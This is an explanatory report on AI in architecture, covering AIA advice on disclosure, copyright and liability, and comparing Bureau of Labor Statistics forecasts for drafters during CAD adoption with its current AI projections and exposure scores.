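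The AIA says there is no settled standard for telling clients about the use of AI. It recommends disclosure when AI contributed substantially to something the client will rely on, such as a rendering or a building code analysis. A note with the document is often enough. The AIA warns firms against promising to disclose every tool with AI features, because so much ordinary software now has them that a firm could not keep the promise.

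Architects' contracts often transfer or license the copyright in the drawings to the client. If AI generated part of a drawing from a prompt, the firm may have no copyright in that part to transfer, and the American Institute of Architects tells firms not to guarantee ownership of anything they can't show to be human work. Professional liability policies also commonly exclude promises that go beyond the ordinary standard of care, so a firm that guarantees its AI-assisted drawings are free of errors could have to pay for a mistake itself.

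Insurers are beginning to change their policies as well. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. These apply to general liability policies, not the professional liability policies that normally cover design errors, so they are only an early sign of what architects may face. AIA recommends that firms have their professional liability insurer review their AI policy before adopting it. AIA also expects courts to settle many questions about AI liability in medicine and law before those questions reach architecture.

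In the meantime, a firm's records may determine both who owns a plan and who pays for its mistakes, but the two questions need different evidence. To claim copyright, the firm should keep the AI's first version to show which parts the architect redesigned. To defend itself after an accident, it needs to show who checked the escape routes, which rules they applied, and what they corrected. A log of 624 prompts would not prove what the architect redesigned or who checked the plan.

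## How accurate were forecasts about CAD, and what do forecasters of AI do differently?

Most British architecture practices expect AI to reduce staff across the profession. It is too early to know whether they are right, but we can check earlier forecasts about CAD. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics expected 12 percent more drafters in 2000 than in 1988, but there were 7 percent fewer. Its forecast for architects was almost exactly right. The Bureau still makes projections in much the same way, and it expects AI to help architects and engineers about as much as earlier software did. Its record with CAD therefore gives some idea of how far to trust its forecasts about AI.

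### Projected and actual jobs

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) compares its old projections with what happened. *Evaluating the BLS 1988–2000 employment projections* (Alpert and Auyer, 2003) covers the period when CAD reached most offices, and an earlier Bureau evaluation covers 1984–95. The table gives jobs in thousands. The error is the difference between the projected and actual figures, divided by the actual figure.

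| Occupation | Period | Jobs at start | Projected | Actual | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafters | 1984–95 | 326 | 367 | 315 | 16.8% |
| Drafters | 1988–2000 | 319 | 358 | 296 | 21.0% |
| Architects | 1988–2000 | 86 | 107 | 105 | 2.0% |
| Mechanical engineers | 1984–95 | 231 | 309 | 233 | 32.3% |
| Mechanical engineers | 1988–2000 | 225 | 269 | 223 | 20.7% |
| Civil engineers | 1984–95 | 188 | 243 | 188 | 29.3% |
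| Civil engineers | 1988–2000 | 186 | 219 | 206 | 6.2% |

All of these projections were too high. The Bureau twice expected drafting to grow, and both times it shrank. But the projections for drafters were not unusually bad, since the average error across the 338 occupations that Alpert and Auyer checked was 23.2 percent.

The Bureau was much worse at predicting decline than growth. Of the 117 occupations that shrank between 1984 and 1995, it had expected only 37 to shrink. Of the 106 that shrank between 1988 and 2000, it had expected 32 to. In that second period it got the direction right for 234 of the 338 occupations, compared with the 232 it would have got right by predicting growth for all of them.

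The size of the Bureau's error about drafters depends on which count we use. In the household survey, the number of drafters fell by 26 percent between 1989 and 2001, which makes the error much larger than the table shows. The Bureau's own count dropped from 296,000 in 2000 to 216,000 in 2002. Few occupations lose 27 percent of their jobs in two years, so the new list of occupations that the Bureau adopted in between probably explains most of the drop. That also means part of the 40 percent fall since 1982 comes from a change of definition.

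### How the Bureau builds a projection

The Bureau first projects the labour force and the economy as a whole, and then the number of jobs in each industry. Finally it estimates each occupation's share of the jobs in each industry, which it calls the staffing pattern. The number of drafters is the sum over all industries:

*E* = *N*₁*s*₁ + *N*₂*s*₂ + *N*₃*s*₃ + …

Here *N* is the number of jobs in an industry and *s* is the share that drafters hold.

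Suppose an engineering industry has 1,000,000 jobs, and 30,000 of them, or 3 percent, are for drafters. The Bureau correctly expects the industry to grow to 1,200,000 jobs. The number of drafters will rise to 36,000 if their share stays at 3 percent, but fall to 24,000 if CAD cuts it to 2 percent. The Bureau could therefore be right about the industry and still wrongly predict growth in drafting jobs because it assumed a constant share.

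In the mid-1980s the Bureau's guidelines made such mistakes likely. An analyst who expected a "significant" change in a share changed it by 10 to 20 percent. In the example, a cut of that size gives between 28,800 and 32,400 drafters, still far too many. Analysts could make larger changes only if they classed them as "very significant". About ten years later the Bureau raised "significant" to 35 percent, which would give 23,400 drafters.

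To find the source of its errors, the Bureau recalculated each projection twice, once using actual industry employment totals with projected staffing patterns, and once using projected totals with actual staffing patterns. For drafters in 1988–2000, the error would have been 25.1 percent with the actual totals but only 6.3 percent with the actual staffing patterns. So the Bureau had mainly misjudged what share of each industry's workers would be drafters.

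The reverse was true in 1984–95. The error would have been 3.4 percent with correct industry totals and 10.9 percent with correct staffing patterns. The Bureau had expected manufacturing, which employed many drafters, to grow, but imports and cuts in defence spending helped to shrink it. We can therefore learn little about CAD from the first miss.

Alpert and Auyer don't explain the second miss, but it is consistent with the spread of cheap computers in the 1990s, when architects and engineers began to do more of their own drawing. Something similar happened to secretaries. The Bureau expected 385,000 more of them by 2000, but there were 59,000 fewer, partly because managers had started to do their own typing and filing.

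Staffing patterns were the main source of error for 54 percent of all the occupations, and industry totals were the main source for 21 percent. One reason is that a staffing pattern depends on how quickly firms buy a tool and whom they ask to use it, and both are hard to predict from the past when the tool is new.

Luck helped the forecast for architects a little. Its error was 2.0 percent because two small mistakes partly cancelled out. With correct industry totals, the error would have been 4.1 percent, which would still have been excellent.

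The Bureau sometimes overestimates technology's effect on jobs. It expected automation to cut the number of hand packers by 12 percent between 1988 and 2000, but the number rose by 60 percent. It expected bar code readers to slow the hiring of cashiers, but the number of cashiers grew by 42 percent. The Bureau was more consistently too cautious, predicting growth of 10 to 20 percent for a third of all occupations, about twice as many as grew by that much.

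### Predictions that drafters would disappear

People who worked close to CAD tended to make the opposite mistake. Trushell, who studied the two Scottish practices, expected architectural technicians to disappear. Almost forty years later, the Bureau of Labor Statistics still counted 104,100 architectural and civil drafters in the United States. This is a loose test, because Trushell was writing about Britain and the American figure includes people who draw roads and bridges.

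His prediction was reasonable given how few people one of his practices needed to design a hospital. But a single office can't show how many more drawings clients will want, or whether technicians will become the people who run the software. A large firm in Kaplinski's study expected to displace two-thirds of its drafters before 1985. It may have been right about itself, but its forecast would have been a poor guide to the country as a whole. Cooley did rather better on working conditions, since Trushell confirmed half of his fourteen predictions.

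In *The Future Impact of Automation on Workers* (1986), the economists Wassily Leontief and Faye Duchin compared scenarios in which computers spread at different speeds, rather than relying on a single forecast. They used an input–output model, which tracks what each industry buys from the others. Comparing scenarios lets readers see how much depends on the speed of adoption, but it still requires an assumption about how many drafters a firm with CAD will employ, which the Bureau got wrong.

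### How the Bureau treats AI

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026), which covers 2025 to 2035, assumes that technology will advance at its historical pace. It warns that if technology advances much faster, the method is "unlikely to yield reasonable results". The Bureau says it has no data showing which industries AI will make more productive, and it adjusts for new technology only where it finds convincing evidence.

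The Bureau also assumes full employment, so if AI made every industry equally more productive, its projections would show higher output and the same number of jobs. A student can use the projections to see which occupations may grow faster than others, but they are not designed to show whether AI will cause mass unemployment.

*Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections* (Machovec, Rieley and Rolen, 2025) defends this caution by citing two earlier decisions. In the 2010s, for example, the Bureau decided that self-driving vehicles did not justify lowering its projections for truck drivers. The number of heavy truck drivers then rose from about 1.7 million in 2012 to more than 2.2 million in 2023, so the Bureau was right to wait.

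The other example is people who process photographic film. The Bureau projected that digital cameras would help reduce their employment by 23.6 percent between 2004 and 2014. It fell by 67 percent, from 86,300 to 28,800. The Bureau had expected more than twice as many jobs as remained, even though digital cameras were already on sale when it made the projection.

For architecture and engineering, Machovec and colleagues expect productivity gains similar to those from software in earlier decades. They argue that engineering takes specialised knowledge, that the law requires engineers to approve the work, and that demand for engineering is strong. In effect, the Bureau already bases its forecast for AI on what happened with technologies like CAD. The table shows the results.

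| Occupation | Period | Jobs at start | Projected jobs | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All drafters | 2025–35 | 180,200 | 181,400 | +1% |
| Architectural and civil drafters | 2025–35 | 104,100 | 109,500 | +5% |
| Mechanical drafters | 2025–35 | 42,100 | 39,600 | −6% |
| Electrical and electronics drafters | 2025–35 | 18,900 | 18,200 | −3% |
| Architects | 2024–34 | 123,600 | 128,400 | +4% |
| Civil engineers | 2023–33 | 341,800 | 363,900 | +6.5% |
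| Electrical engineers | 2023–33 | 189,100 | 206,300 | +9% |

The Bureau of Labor Statistics based its figures for engineers on what it knew in June 2024, and AI has changed a lot since then. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* lists the fields where the Bureau has since made most of its AI-related changes: computing, business administration, law, and a group that covers the arts, design and media. Architecture and engineering are not on the list. The Bureau does say that AI is making architects' design work more efficient, but it expects them to use the time saved to get more involved in the rest of the building process.

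The Bureau of Labor Statistics now projects slight growth in drafting jobs, which looks optimistic. A year earlier, it had expected drafters to lose 600 jobs between 2024 and 2034, but they lost about 11,900 in the first year, before the Bureau made its new projection. Some of that loss may be sampling error, since the figures are survey estimates. If the new projection overestimates employment as much as the one for 2000 did, there will be about 150,000 drafters in 2035.

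All the expected growth is among architectural and civil drafters. Their larger role in early design may well have protected them from CAD, but it protects them less from generative AI, which architects already use mostly for early design.

### What exposure scores measure

The biggest difference from the 1980s is that forecasters now score occupations by how much of their work AI could do. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* combines five such scores, which ask three different questions:

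- Felten, Raj and Seamans asked people whether ten uses of AI were related to the abilities that each job needs.
- Eloundou and colleagues, and separately Eisfeldt and colleagues, estimated whether a language model could cut the time for each task by at least half.
- Researchers at Anthropic and at Microsoft matched records of how people use Claude and Copilot to the tasks in each occupation.

The Bureau ranks all occupations on each score. It then takes the median of an occupation's three theoretical ranks and the median of its two ranks for actual use. For example, an occupation with theoretical ranks of 60, 80 and 90 out of 100 and usage ranks of 30 and 50 would have medians of 80 and 40. A clustering program uses these pairs of medians to sort occupations into low, moderate, high and very high exposure.

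According to TechInformed, 206 of the 831 occupations that the Bureau covers, about a quarter, are in the top category. The categories are based on rank, so some occupations would be in the top one even if AI could do very little, and others in the bottom one even if it could do nearly everything. The Bureau says that a category is not a forecast of jobs, pay or productivity.

The scores also probably miss much of what current systems can do in a design office. The theoretical ones assume AI no better than that of mid-2023, and most of the five leave out image generation, which many architects use AI for.

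### Scoring CAD in 1980

Nobody gave occupations exposure scores for CAD. But we can guess what each method would have found in 1980, using what Kaplinski's firms reported.

| Method | What a researcher would have asked about CAD | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities | Does it relate to abilities the job needs, such as a steady hand? | Drafters near the top, with many people who never draw |
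| Time per task | Does it at least halve the time for each task? | Drafters high, architects much lower |
| Actual use | Who is using the terminals? | Electronics, aircraft and car firms high, architects very low |

Scoring occupations by the abilities they require would have been the least useful way to forecast CAD's effects. Drafters and dentists both need a steady hand, but a drawing program doesn't help dentists treat teeth.

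Scoring each task by how much time CAD saved would have worked better. CAD mainly sped up changes to drawings, so changes would have counted as exposed and first drawings would not. Drafters spent far more of their day on changes than architects did, so the method would have correctly ranked drafters as more exposed.

The method would have missed two things that mattered a great deal for jobs. It counts a task done twice as fast the same as one done 20 times as fast. It also treats tasks as independent, a limitation the Bureau acknowledges. Once an architect could revise a drawing in minutes, explaining the change to a drafter was often not worth the time. Drafters then lost the whole job, including the parts that CAD had not made faster.

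Architects hardly used CAD in 1980, so a forecast based on usage records would have looked reassuring for them, but by 1995 most larger architecture firms relied on it. Those records might still have predicted job losses fairly well, since architectural and civil drafters have kept their jobs better than mechanical drafters. That would have been partly luck, because the price of a terminal was the main reason architects used CAD so little in 1980.

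None of the methods could have predicted whether jobs would grow or shrink. Architects' exposure to CAD rose enormously between 1988 and 2000, and so did their number. To predict jobs from exposure, a forecaster still has to estimate how much more work clients will order and who will do it. The Bureau could at least use exposure scores to identify where its staffing patterns are most likely to be wrong, and publish a range for those occupations instead of one number.

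### Was CAD chosen because it ended mildly?

One objection is that CAD is only one technology, and that people cite it because most designers kept their jobs. Alpert and Auyer's figures for other occupations, again in thousands of jobs, partly support this objection.

| Occupation | New technology | Jobs in 1988 | Projected for 2000 | Actual in 2000 | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typesetting machine operators | Desktop publishing | 39 | 45 | 13 | −66% |
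| Typists and word processors | Office computers | 985 | 924 | 482 | −51% |
| Drafters | CAD | 319 | 358 | 296 | −7% |
| Travel agents | Online booking | 142 | 219 | 133 | −6% |
| Secretaries (except legal and medical) | Office computers | 2,903 | 3,288 | 2,845 | −2% |
| Bank tellers | Cash machines | 522 | 546 | 555 | +6% |
| Cashiers | Bar code readers | 2,310 | 2,614 | 3,289 | +42% |

Drafters fall between typesetters, whose example could frighten architects, and bank tellers, whose example could calm them. CAD was therefore not the mildest case available. But we can't infer from these examples what usually happens, because they too were picked after the results were known.

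Looking at occupations separately provides a little more evidence, because CAD affected them differently. Mechanical drafting, for example, lost almost half its jobs between 2008 and 2025, which is hardly "mild". But these occupations shared one tool and one economy, so they provide much less evidence than the same number of separate technologies would.

A fairer test would start by listing every occupation exposed to a new tool, then follow them all. The Bureau's exposure categories will make this possible for AI, because the Bureau published them before anyone knew the outcome. In 2035 researchers can check whether the most exposed occupations shrank compared with the rest, though that will be too late to help anyone who has to choose a career now.

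A sensible way to choose a comparison is to ask who will do the work once the tool arrives, before looking at how each case turned out. An architect who uses AI to produce drawings that a junior would have made is in much the same position as one who used CAD to take over drafting. A homeowner who gets a usable plan from a chatbot and never calls an architect is more like a traveller who books a flight online. If AI made the drawings unnecessary, for example by sending instructions straight to machines on the building site, film processing would be a closer comparison than either.

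The date of the comparison also matters. By 2000 travel agents had lost only 6 percent of their jobs, but online booking was still new. The number of drafters was still rising in 1985, so anyone who assessed CAD's effect then could have concluded that it was harmless.
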